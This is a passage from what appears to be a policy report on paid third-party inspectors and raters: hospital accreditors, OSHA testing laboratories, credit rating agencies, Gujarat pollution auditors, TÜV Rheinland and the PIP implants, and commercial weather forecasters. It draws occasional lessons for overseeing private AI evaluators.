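The main complaint, made in comments on a 2024 CMS proposal, is that the two teams saw the hospital at different times. Staff leave, equipment breaks, and a hospital may change its practices straight after the accreditor's visit. This is a fair point, but it doesn't clearly favour the accreditors, because a new fault would raise the disparity rate while repairing an old one before the state arrived would lower it. CMS was also supposed to leave out problems that had probably arisen since the first visit.

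The kind of deficiency also matters. In early 2020 the Joint Commission missed serious faults in the physical environment, which includes fire safety, at 35% of the hospitals in its sample, and other health and safety faults at 8%. In 2019 the pattern was reversed, with 23% for the physical environment and 31% for everything else. A building probably changes less in two months than the care inside it, so physical faults found on re-inspection are more likely to have been there the first time. But missing a fire-code violation may be weak evidence of how well an accreditor judges surgery or infection control.

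Inspectors also differ from one another. CMS thinks differences in training may explain part of the disparity, and the teams whose findings accreditors have to match come from many separate state agencies. The disparity rate has no baseline for how often two state teams disagree about the same hospital, so we can't tell how much of the disparity is the accreditors' fault. If state teams disagreed with each other at 30% of hospitals, a disparity rate of 42% would look fairly ordinary.

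The accreditors' strongest objection is that the samples are small. State inspectors re-checked about 3% of deemed hospitals in 2019. The 2020 sample had 40 hospitals, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points, so the rise from 42% to 45% could be due to chance. Comparisons between accreditors are even less reliable. DNV's rate went from 43% to 67%, but the second figure is based on 6 hospitals out of 9 and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 88%. CMS warns that a high rate doesn't necessarily mean poor work, and it publishes no rate for samples of fewer than five.

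None of this removes the disparity. At well over a third of the more than 200 hospitals sampled over 2018 and 2019, accreditors missed something that the state considered serious. The finding had little effect on the accreditors' standing with the government. From fiscal 2011 to 2021, CMS decided 43 renewal applications from accreditors of all kinds and granted every one in full. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* announced another renewal, from July 2025 to July 2030. Congress had given CMS the power to dismiss the Joint Commission, but refusal would have been difficult because state inspectors or smaller accreditors would have had to take on almost 3,000 hospitals, and nobody had built the capacity for that.

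A government could re-check private AI evaluators in a similar way, by retesting a sample of the models they had passed. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model for the second test, which is an advantage hospital inspectors don't have. But hospital inspectors share a written list of conditions and a definition of a serious deficiency. AI testers have no agreed equivalent, so two teams could disagree simply because they were looking for different things.

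### Watching the inspectors at work

In 2018, CMS began trying a method in which government observers accompanied the accreditor's team instead of inspecting the hospital again. By August 2019 they had observed 30 inspections in 17 states, including 11 at general hospitals. They saw some accreditors keep to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more attention. Some used yes-or-no checklists where state inspectors would have investigated further, and some may have accepted a hospital's word without checking records or looking for themselves. The disparity rate could not have shown this because it measured only whether accreditors had missed problems, not why they missed them.

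The new method has its own measure, the process disparity rate. If an accreditor should examine whether a facility meets 100 conditions and observers see it examine 75, the rate is 25%. In the pilot the average for hospitals was 10%, though CMS cautions against drawing conclusions from so few visits. The 10% isn't comparable with the old 42%, because an accreditor can examine every condition and still overlook problems.

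In 2024 CMS proposed to use both re-inspections and direct observation. Most commenters urged it to drop the re-inspections, partly because they put hospitals through two full inspections within 60 days. CMS agreed. Its final rule, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), keeps only direct observation and takes effect on 16 June 2027.

This will be easier on hospitals and should teach accreditors more, but it gives up the independence of the second inspection. State inspectors used to arrive without knowing the first team's findings, so agreement between the two was evidence about the hospital. An observer who follows the accreditor from room to room sees mostly what the accreditor chooses to look at. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best teams to observed inspections. It says the pilot did not bear this out, but ordinary inspectors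 may still work more carefully when someone is watching them. The final rule requires observers to come unannounced, but CMS says it may have to be flexible about this. In the pilot, it told accreditors in advance so that the teams could arrive together.

CMS used to raise poor performance with accreditors in conversation or by letter. Under the new rule, an accreditor whose score is too low must write a plan of correction within ten business days, and CMS will publish the plan after approving it. One commenter objected that this would expose accreditors to lawsuits and might influence hospitals' choice of accreditor. CMS replied that helping hospitals choose was part of the purpose.

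### Selling advice to the hospitals they judge

Hospitals pay accreditors for inspections, and some also pay them for advice on how to pass. The advice can include a mock inspection with a written report of what the real one would find. After the *Wall Street Journal* raised the issue in 2017, CMS opened an investigation and asked for comments. It received 128, split about evenly on whether the consulting created a conflict of interest. Most of those who saw no conflict were accreditors or facilities that used the consulting. Those who saw one included patient advocates, provider associations and one accreditor.

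Commenters pointed out that the conflict could lead an accreditor to overlook faults at a client's hospital to make its advice seem effective, or to exaggerate them to sell more advice. CMS objected more broadly to a private company that "profits from the performance of the inherently governmental function" of regulating hospitals.

CMS's proposed rule, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (February 2024), would have stopped accreditors from selling advice to a facility before its first inspection, in the 12 months before a later one, or in response to a complaint they had received about it. Accreditors would also have had to send CMS a yearly declaration of each inspector's interests in the facilities they accredited. Some commenters replied that CMS had no authority over accreditors' business practices, and others that the ban might cover ordinary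 training courses.

The final rule of June 2026 kept most of the proposal. It restricts paid consulting, including the use and timing of mock inspections, and defines consulting, which the proposal did not. Owners, inspectors and other employees may not take part in inspecting a facility in which they have an interest. CMS had proposed to receive declarations every year, but will now see them only on request and when an accreditor applies for approval. Hospitals will still choose and pay their accreditors, as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies.

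### MET Laboratories and the closed list

The Joint Commission owed its special position to a law, while two American product-testing laboratories got theirs from the wording of workplace safety rules. In the early 1970s the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required employers to use electrical equipment that a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" had approved, "such as, but not limited to," Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual. OSHA didn't define the term. In Compliance Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* reports that, as a result, MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, had to prove that it was a laboratory "such as" Underwriters.

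Other rules were stricter. OSHA eventually found the two names in 23 provisions, and 13 of these mentioned no other laboratories. A truck carrying explosives, for instance, had to have a fire extinguisher that one of the two had approved. OSHA had issued a regulation for accrediting other laboratories in 1973 but never put it into practice.

MET sued OSHA, which says in *NRTL Program History and Background* that a court ordered it in 1983 to remove the names. The agency's own final rule, in the Federal Register (1988), instead describes a settlement in which OSHA agreed to keep working on a rule that would delete the names and let other laboratories qualify. OSHA published a proposal in 1984 and then let the work stall. MET sued again, and in December 1987 a judge gave the government 120 days to finish. OSHA issued the rule on 12 April 1988.

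Only one comment had defended the closed list. It came from a contractors' association, which said that people knew and trusted the existing labels. Factory Mutual said many other laboratories were qualified, and a representative of Underwriters told the hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named. Take it out." The delay seems to have happened because a replacement was hard to design. OSHA's 1984 plan, which it later abandoned as cumbersome, included accreditation agencies for laboratories and a role for manufacturers' own certificates.

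The 1988 rule replaced the two names with criteria that any laboratory could try to meet. A laboratory must have the equipment and staff to test the products. It must inspect factories to make sure later units match the one it tested, and check that manufacturers use its label properly. It must also be independent of the products' makers and sellers and of the employers who use them, and have a fair way of handling complaints. OSHA recognises a laboratory only for particular types of equipment, so a small firm could qualify for safety cans alone.

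The established laboratories still had an advantage. OSHA (1995) notes that Underwriters and Factory Mutual received temporary recognition in 1988 without going through the new process, and Underwriters did not have to apply until its five-year recognition ended. MET, the company that had forced the list open, applied in April 1988, the month the rule appeared, and was recognized 13 months later, on 16 May 1989 (OSHA, 2002).

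When OSHA opened the list, it ended a preference it had never justified by comparing laboratories, and it gave manufacturers a choice. The agency now had to judge each laboratory's competence, publish a preliminary finding, hear objections and publish a decision, much as a government would if it licensed private AI evaluators. It also had to monitor the laboratories it had recognised, all of which depended on manufacturers for business. OSHA said it might one day test approved products to see whether they met the standards, but the rule did not commit it to doing so. Without such tests, nobody could compare how often laboratories approved dangerous products, though manufacturers could compare their prices and speed.

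## For-profit raters and the question of who pays them, 1975 to 2025

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay on time, usually with AAA as the top grade. The borrower usually chooses the agency and pays it. The three largest agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, are for-profit companies. Before the financial crisis of 2008, they gave AAA grades to many mortgage bonds that later suffered heavy losses, so people suspected that the payments had influenced the grades.

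### How ratings became part of the rules

American brokers must keep enough capital to survive a fall in the value of their investments. When a broker calculates its capital, it must subtract a percentage, called a haircut, from the value of each security it owns. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began setting smaller haircuts for bonds with good grades from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". If the haircut were 5% for well-graded bonds and 15% for poorly graded ones, a broker with $100 million of bonds could count $95 million if they were well graded but only $85 million if they were poorly graded. Brokers therefore had a reason to want bonds with good grades even if they didn't believe the grades.

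In a 1976 letter, the SEC made clear that "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" meant Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The SEC had intended the term only for the haircut rule, but it spread to other regulations, laws and private contracts. Thirty years after introducing the term, the SEC acknowledged that it had never defined it. As with OSHA's "nationally recognized" laboratories, the government had given a few established firms official weight without comparing their work with anyone else's.

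Congress began to regulate credit rating agencies in 2006, after they failed to warn investors about the collapse of the energy company Enron. In 2010 it told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. But the law still let the rating agencies decide their own ratings and methods, as the Congressional Research Service's *Standard & Poor's Downgrade of U.S. Government Long-Term Debt* (2011) explains.

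Until the 1970s, investors bought the agencies' ratings. The agencies then began charging the issuer, meaning whoever was selling the bond. An issuer wants a high grade because it can then borrow at a lower interest rate.

### When honesty pays

A rater that gives a client a falsely high grade gains F, which includes the fee and any future work from the client. If people find out, it loses business worth R. The chance that they find out is q, so the lie costs qR on average. The rater does better by staying honest when

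qR > F.

Suppose a rater gains $1 million (F) by lying, loses $50 million (R) if caught, and has a 5% chance (q) of being caught. Lying costs it $2.5 million on average, so honesty is more profitable. If q falls to 1%, the average cost drops to $0.5 million and lying becomes more profitable. Lying is also more profitable if q stays at 5% but the client is a bank that brings $4 million of business.

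*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models credit rating agencies' conflict of interest. In the model, agencies inflate grades more when more investors take grades at face value, and when the expected damage to their reputation is low. That expected damage is roughly the chance that a false grade is discovered multiplied by the harm to the agency's reputation if it is. In a boom, discovery is less likely because few borrowers default. Official recognition probably reduced the harm, since issuers still needed grades from recognised agencies after those agencies had made bad mistakes.

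S&P later admitted that business considerations had affected its work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P* lists the facts that the company accepted in 2015. S&P had promised investors that business relationships would not affect its ratings. But when its executives decided whether to update the model for one class of complex bonds, they considered how the update would affect relations with issuers. In 2007 S&P also kept issuing positive grades to bonds even though people at the company knew that borrowers had fallen behind on many of the home loans behind them.

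### Choosing the kindest rater

Ratings can be too high even if every rater is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's, as saying that a bank that disliked one agency's view could try another, and that banks "pay only if [the ratings agency] delivers the desired rating".

Suppose a complex bond deserves 70 points out of 100, and each agency is equally likely to give it 60 or 80, so each is right on average. If the issuer collects two independent grades and publishes only the higher one, it will publish 80 three times out of four, and the average published grade will be 75. With three agencies, the average rises to 77.5. For a simple bond that agencies grade at either 69 or 71, publishing the highest of three grades raises the average only to 70.75.

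Skreta and Veldkamp use this mechanism to explain the timing of the inflated ratings. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but they gained little from shopping around for them until securities became complex enough for the agencies to disagree. In their model, more competition makes the bias worse. Having investors commission the ratings reduces the bias, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that the market for ratings could then collapse, because ratings are easy to copy and each investor would rather let somebody else buy them.

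AI developers could shop for verdicts in the same way, by commissioning reports from several evaluators and publishing only the most favourable one. Readers could allow for this if they knew how many reports the developer had commissioned.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew into a serious third competitor, grades from Moody's and S&P went up and became worse at predicting defaults. The grades also agreed less closely with the interest rates that investors demanded.

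The timing alone doesn't prove that Fitch's growth was the cause, because something else may have affected both its market share and the grades. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question and tried to correct for this problem. Evidence from government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that from 2000 to 2016, grades from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained it.

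### An experiment with paid auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has used private auditors to check factory pollution since 1996. Factories that might pollute heavily must hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator can close a factory or cut off its electricity, but it considered the audits too unreliable to act on. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

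Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly put 233 factories under new rules and left another 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central pool.
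- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of factories under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air), but the colleges found 59% of them above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

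| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

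Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. The dirtiest factories made most of the reduction, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the gap, and capping the top 1% of readings reduced it to 0.11 standard deviations.

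Because the four changes were tested together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. In terms of the inequality, the repeat readings raised q and the accuracy pay raised R. Random assignment reduced F because a factory could no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy pay had an effect, since reported pollution under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when that pay began. But the researchers introduced it for all the auditors under the new rules at the same time, so another change at that point may have contributed to the rise.

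The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat readings would do little if factories could still choose auditors known for leniency, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Re-checking hospitals in the United States produced a disparity rate, but accreditors' pay never depended on it.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. In Gujarat a second laboratory could measure the same chimney days later, and the regulator could punish the factory. AI testers could repeat a capability test in the same way, but not a judgment about danger.

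### Standard & Poor's downgrades the United States

On 5 August 2011 S&P lowered the US government's long-term credit rating from AAA to AA+, the first of the three big agencies to do so. Congress had just passed the Budget Control Act to reduce future deficits. S&P judged that the act did not go far enough and that American policymaking had become less stable and predictable.

S&P had shown the Treasury its analysis that afternoon, and officials found a $2 trillion mistake. ENEWSPF's *Just the Facts* (2011) reproduces a statement in which John Bellows, a Treasury official, explained it. Congress's budget office had estimated that the act would save $2.1 trillion over ten years, compared with a forecast in which certain spending grew with inflation, at about 2.5% a year. S&P subtracted that $2.1 trillion from a forecast in which the same spending grew at nearly 5% a year. Compared with this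 higher forecast, the act would save more than $4 trillion, so S&P had overstated future deficits by about $2 trillion.

S&P corrected its figures and went ahead with the downgrade that day. Bellows accused it of replacing an economic reason with a political one. Standard & Poor's (2011) replied that its ratings depend mainly on the next three to five years, when the correction made little difference. The correction lowered projected debt in 2015 from 81% of GDP to 79%, but lowered the 2021 projection from 93% to 85%.

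The economist John Taylor, in Economics One's *Treasury Versus S&P on the Downgrade* (2011), called the disagreement between the Treasury and S&P a dispute about assumptions rather than a mathematical error. A forecaster may reasonably assume that spending will grow faster, but it can't calculate a saving from one forecast and subtract it from another. S&P's head of sovereign ratings said the company agreed with the Treasury about which forecast to use, according to the Inquirer's *US lays out argument against S&P downgrade*.

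Bellows's more serious charge was that S&P kept its verdict after losing one of the arguments for it. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the other arguments were enough, as S&P said, or whether the analysts had already made up their minds.

No government body had the power to overrule the rating, so the Treasury could only argue its case in public. Moody's and Fitch kept the United States at AAA. Bank regulators announced on the day of the downgrade that banks would not have to hold more capital against Treasury bonds.

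On the next trading day, investors rushed to buy the Treasury bonds that S&P had just downgraded. The interest rate on ten-year bonds fell from 2.56% to 2.32%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treasury bond yields plunge as panicked buyers ignore downgrade* (2011), or to 2.40%, according to Econbrowser's *Losing your AAA*. If investors had become more worried about default, they should have demanded a higher rate. But American shares fell by almost 7% that day, and frightened investors had few other places to put so much money. The fall in rates suggests that S&P changed few minds about default, but does not prove S&P wrong.

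The Congressional Research Service points out that a rating usually has more effect when investors know little about the borrower and the bond seldom changes hands. Investors could judge the US government's creditworthiness for themselves, but they knew far less about the loans inside a complex mortgage bond. This lack of knowledge gave ratings of mortgage bonds more influence and also made mistakes in them harder for investors to notice.

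### The lawsuit and the charge of revenge

In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P for $5 billion, alleging that it had given deceptive ratings to mortgage securities between 2004 and 2007 to win fees. That September S&P told the court that the suit was retaliation for its downgrade of the United States, CNNMoney (2013) reported. S&P was the only big agency that had downgraded the country and the only one the department had sued (Insurance Journal, *S&P Says Federal $5B Fraud Lawsuit 'Retaliation' for U.S. Downgrade*, 2013).

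Harold McGraw, the chairman of S&P's parent company, told the court that Timothy Geithner, then Treasury secretary, had called days after the downgrade and warned that S&P's conduct would be "looked at very carefully", according to The Hill's *S&P chief*. Business Insider's *S&P Says That Tim Geithner Called To Threaten Them After They Downgraded* reported that Geithner denied the charge through a spokesperson.

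Attorney General Eric Holder said the investigation had begun in November 2009, almost two years before the downgrade. The downgrade therefore can't explain why the department opened the investigation, though it could have influenced the decision to sue.

The two sides settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion. S&P withdrew the claim of retaliation and acknowledged that the documents it had received from the government did not support it. This retraction is weaker evidence than a court's finding would have been, because S&P had a commercial reason to end an expensive case and, as ThinkAdvisor's *S&P to Pay $1.5 Billion Fine to US States Over Mortgage* (2015) reports, settled without admitting wrongdoing. But Moody's had not downgraded the United States, and in January 2017 it also agreed to pay nearly $864 million over similar ratings, which makes retaliation a less likely explanation for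 the case against S&P.

The other agencies eventually lowered their ratings of the United States too, Fitch to AA+ on 1 August 2023 and Moody's from its top grade on 16 May 2025. Treasury secretaries from both parties objected, Janet Yellen to Fitch's decision and Scott Bessent to Moody's. Days after the Moody's downgrade, weak demand at an auction pushed the interest rate on 20-year bonds to 5.125%, the highest since November 2023, according to The Daily Upside's *Weak Treasury Auction Sends Stocks Tumbling*. Investors were also worried about a large tax bill that week, so the downgrade was at most part of the cause.

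The later downgrades do not show that S&P was right in 2011, because Fitch and Moody's had many more years of deficits to consider and knew what S&P had decided. The United States has kept paying its debts, but that does not show S&P was wrong, since a borrower rated AA+ should also do so.

### What TÜV Rheinland was paid to check

In Europe the maker of a high-risk medical device must hire a private certifier, called a notified body, before it can sell the device. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, to certify its silicone breast implants. According to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), TÜV had to assess PIP's quality system for designing, making and inspecting the implants, and to examine the design file. TÜV approved the quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times.

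TÜV assessed PIP's design file and procedures but did not test the implants, though a patient could easily have taken the certificate as a verdict on the implant itself. PIP was filling many of the implants with an industrial-grade silicone that did not match the gel in its file. By the time French government inspectors discovered this in 2010, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*.

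TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it with false records, and French criminal courts agreed that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. Civil courts had to decide whether TÜV should have noticed the fraud anyway. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that an appeal court cleared TÜV in July 2015, after the company had maintained that its task was only to inspect the manufacturing process.

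In February 2017, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that a certifier, or "notified body", has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. But if it has evidence that a device may break the rules, it must take all necessary steps to meet its obligations.

France's top court applied this in October 2018 and overturned the ruling that had cleared TÜV. TÜV's auditors had said they checked PIP's records of raw materials. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that further investigation might have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable.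 DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, about €40 million in all. That May the Paris appeal court also found TÜV liable, but only from September 2006 to April 2010, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

Accounts of the next round differ but are compatible. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the top court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability in May 2023. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant* (2023) said that the same court had quashed all or part of the appeal judgments and sent the case to Lyon. A court can confirm that a certifier was at fault and still order another court to reconsider other parts of the case.

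The honesty inequality applies to carelessness as well as lying if F is the money a certifier saves by not looking. Damages of €40 million add to R, although TÜV's came more than ten years after the discovery. But if a certifier's duty begins only when it has evidence, it has a reason not to collect any. TÜV got into trouble partly because its auditors said they had checked the purchase records, which they had no general duty to open under the 2017 ruling.

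## Who may issue a weather warning, 1991 to 2026

Unlike patients whose implants contained the wrong gel, anybody can see whether a rain forecast was right. Outsiders can therefore score public and commercial forecasters against the same weather, and researchers did so with almost 13 million American rain forecasts from 2008 to 2010. The government usually scored better than the most popular commercial forecaster. By then the two sides had been arguing for years about how much the government should give away, which the scores could not settle.

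### Complaints about free forecasts

The US National Weather Service promised in 1991 not to compete with private firms, but some firms thought it was breaking that promise. While preparing *Fair Weather*, the National Research Council asked everyone involved for examples of recent conflicts. Only private companies replied, and the council printed their complaints anonymously beside the agency's answers.

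Two of the complaints were about official scales of danger. In one, a company that had developed an index of ultraviolet radiation accused the Weather Service of rushing to copy it at public expense. The Weather Service replied that the Environmental Protection Agency had asked for an index in 1993. The Weather Service issued its index for only 58 cities, later refused a request to cover 160, and gave companies the data to cover the rest.

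The other scale was wind chill, which combines temperature and wind to show how cold it feels. A company said the official formula was known to exaggerate the cold, causing schools and businesses to close unnecessarily. The company had already applied for a patent on its own index when the Weather Service announced a new formula for the winter of 2001. The agency said it had tested the new formula on volunteers in a Toronto wind tunnel as part of a long research effort. It also said scientists had agreed for eight years that a better index was possible, which partly supports the company's criticism. As a commercial rival, the company had a reason to point out a weakness in the official scale, but it also wanted to own the replacement, which other forecasters might then have had to pay to use.

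Other firms were already selling forecasts for 7 and 14 days ahead, and they objected to government forecasts for the same periods. The agency answered that it knew of no policy that allowed it to withhold information taxpayers had paid for.

The National Academies' *Improving the Effectiveness of the Weather Enterprise*, the recommendations chapter of *Fair Weather*, argued against any fixed line between the sectors. Whether a private firm "could" provide a service was a poor test, because firms could do much of what the Weather Service did but might choose not to, or might stop when profits fell. When Congress told the Weather Service to drop its farm forecasts, some state governments took them over, but elsewhere nobody did. Technology would also make any precise division out of date. And since the agency has to make ordinary forecasts to issue warnings, it might as well publish those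 forecasts too.

The council wanted the Weather Service to adopt a procedure for deciding disputed cases. An independent committee of users, companies, academics and officials would advise on which products to add or drop, and a neutral host such as the American Meteorological Society would hold regular meetings where each side could complain about the others. The council also sided with the firms in saying that the agency should stop making products for particular customers, such as those one of its offices had recently made for newspapers. But it had seen little quantitative evidence that the agency's actions had cost companies money. Because the proposed committee could only advise, a firm that lost a dispute would still have nowhere to appeal except Congress.

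### The Santorum bill

In December 2004 the Weather Service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), removed the promise not to compete with private companies from its policy and said only that it would "give due consideration" to them, according to Computerwoche's *Online data storm brewing at National Weather Service* (2005). In April 2005 Rick Santorum, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, introduced a bill to restore the promise as law.

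AccuWeather, one of the largest private forecasters, is based in Pennsylvania. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Trump's Pick to Lead Weather Agency Spent 30 Years Fighting It* reports that a representative of the company had visited Santorum that year to complain that the government was giving forecasts away. AccuWeather employees had donated $13,740 to Santorum and the Republican Party over three elections. The company denies inspiring the bill, and both it and Santorum deny that the donations secured any favors.

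The *National Weather Services Duties Act of 2005* would have left the Weather Service free to issue severe weather warnings to the public. With few exceptions, it could not have provided any other product "that is or could be provided by the private sector" unless companies were unwilling or unable to do so. *Fair Weather* had rejected this test two years earlier. The bill would also have repealed the section of the 1890 act that the Weather Service relied on for its duty to forecast.

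The bill's wording was hard to follow. It listed "core forecast information" among the agency's duties but exempted only severe weather warnings from the ban on competition, so a firm could have argued that the agency had to produce forecasts but could not publish them. Masters (2005), a meteorologist, also found the bill confusing in his critical blog post *Follow-up on NWS Duties Act of 2005 discussion*.

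The firms had a case. Barry Myers, then AccuWeather's executive vice president, complained to ABC News in *Storm Brewing Over Weather Service Access* (2005) that his company had to compete with the government as well as with other companies. Santorum argued that NOAA's new policy distracted the Weather Service from collecting data and warning people about dangerous weather. According to Nextgov's *Santorum* (2005), supporters also accused the agency of sometimes withholding important data, including reports from aircraft sent into hurricanes. The bill would have required the agency to release everything to everyone at the same time, and barred officials from sharing information early if it could move a market, such as the one for natural gas.

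But it would also have restricted what officials could say after a forecast was out, allowing them to add comments only through another formal release. NextTV's *Storm Clouds Over Washington* quotes the lawyer for the agency's staff union, who feared an end to television interviews with government hurricane forecasters, which are part of the warning during a hurricane.

According to Bloomberg Businessweek, private forecasters did not want responsibility for severe storm warnings. Their greater legal liability is part of the reason. The bill, which died in committee, would have given companies the everyday forecasts that attract advertising and left the government with the rare ones where a mistake can kill people.

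NOAA revised its partnership policy in 2006. By then, the firms had lost their written guarantee but gained a better chance to be heard. In *Crossroads in Weather History*, Louis Uccellini, who had become director of the Weather Service by 2020, and Romano (2020) credit *Fair Weather* with the revision. They say it advised accepting grey areas and settling them through discussion.

### Storm names, apps and a nominee

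In the autumn of 2012 the Weather Channel, a cable network, began naming winter storms. The Weather Service told its forecasters not to use the names, but the government had no power to stop the channel. A tropical storm gets its name when its winds reach 39 miles per hour, but American forecasters had no agreed threshold for winter storms, so the channel used its own judgment. It argued that a name makes a storm easier to follow, especially on social media. AccuWeather accused it of degrading the profession. In 2015 the British and Irish state weather services began naming storms together, which gave the names official backing there.

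Barry Myers, AccuWeather's chief executive since 2007, now used the consultation process to push for limits on the Weather Service. He helped draft a 2012 policy that restricted the agency's development of mobile apps for the public, while AccuWeather was expanding on smartphones. In 2013 he objected to the agency's use of social media to warn people, arguing that it enriched Twitter and Facebook without a proper contract. The talks that *Fair Weather* recommended had reduced open conflict, but they had also given a competitor influence over how the agency reached the public.

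In October 2017 President Trump nominated Myers to run NOAA. Myers valued his stake in AccuWeather at just over $57 million and promised to sell it and resign. He said he had only ever wanted a level playing field. Jane Lubchenco, who had run NOAA under President Obama, said selling the stake and resigning would not remove the conflict of interest because the company belonged to his family. Conrad Lautenbacher, who had run NOAA under President George W. Bush, supported Myers but was a paid member of AccuWeather's board.

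An incident during the nomination showed how public warnings depend on private companies to deliver them. On 6 February 2018 AccuWeather's app told people along the American east coast that a tsunami was coming, when the Weather Service had sent only a test. Myers said the agency had mislabelled the test, while the agency said its coding was correct. People who received the alert had no way of telling that the Weather Service had not issued a real warning.

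The Senate never voted on Myers, and he withdrew in November 2019, citing ill health. Davis (2020) is very critical of him in *Weather Data Privatization Poses Conflicts in a Changing Meteorology Landscape* but accepts this reason as genuine.

### When the forecast says 20%

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked the calibration of 169,163 forecasts from the channel's website, for 42 places, between November 2004 and January 2006. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. The channel made that forecast 4,930 times, and it rained about 270 times, compared with nearly 1,000 if the forecasts had been well calibrated.

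Its forecasts for the next few days were reliable when it gave a chance of rain between 40% and 90%. It overstated the chance of rain mainly when it gave low probabilities, and did so more in the warmer half of the year, when its average same-day forecast was 8.6 percentage points too high, compared with 2.9 points in the cooler half.

The statistician Nate Silver, in an extract published by Econlib, says the channel did this deliberately, because people blame a forecaster for a ruined picnic but treat an unexpected dry day as a bonus. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, admitted to Silver that with unbiased forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble" (quoted in Curry, 2012, *The weatherman is not a moron*).

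Suppose viewers complain ten times as much about surprise rain as about carrying an umbrella for nothing. If p is the chance of rain, a forecaster who wants to minimise complaints should lead them to expect rain when

10p > 1 − p,

which means whenever p is above about 9%. This protects the forecaster, but it costs anyone who uses the number to make a decision. A builder might pay $100 to cover fresh concrete that rain would damage by $1,000. At a 20% chance of rain, covering it is sensible. If the real chance is 5.5%, leaving it uncovered costs only $55 on average.

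Bickel and Kim suggested a different cause. The channel's forecasters chose a description, such as "isolated thunder", rather than a probability, and software changed the numbers just enough to match it. The software seemed to treat every chance below 30% as a dry forecast, so it made little distinction between 5% and 20%. Both explanations may be right, since a company has little reason to fix a tool whose mistakes please viewers.

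By 2008 to 2010, the bias had mostly disappeared. *TWC Central* (2011), a table for seven central states, shows rain 18% of the time after a 20% forecast. The worst of three other regional tables, *TWC East North Central* (2011), shows 14%. These figures combine forecasts for one to nine days ahead and exclude same-day forecasts, so they are not exactly comparable with the earlier 5.5%. Rose had helped with the first study, and the company may have acted on it.

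The long-range forecasts had a different problem. In the first study, the channel gave a 60% chance of rain eight days ahead on 4,082 occasions but a 50% chance on only 95. Its forecasters rarely edited the computer's figures beyond six days, and these forecasts did worse than simply quoting the average chance of rain. The company avoided 50% because it thought people would take the number for ignorance. Where rain falls on about one day in five, though, a 50% forecast means that rain is much more likely than usual. Audiences may prefer a forecaster who sounds sure, but avoiding 50% made the forecasts somewhat less accurate.

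Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, added the Weather Service and another firm, CustomWeather. They collected 12.8 million forecasts for 734 weather stations over two years. To compare them they used a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average squared error ÷ average squared error from always giving the average chance of rain).

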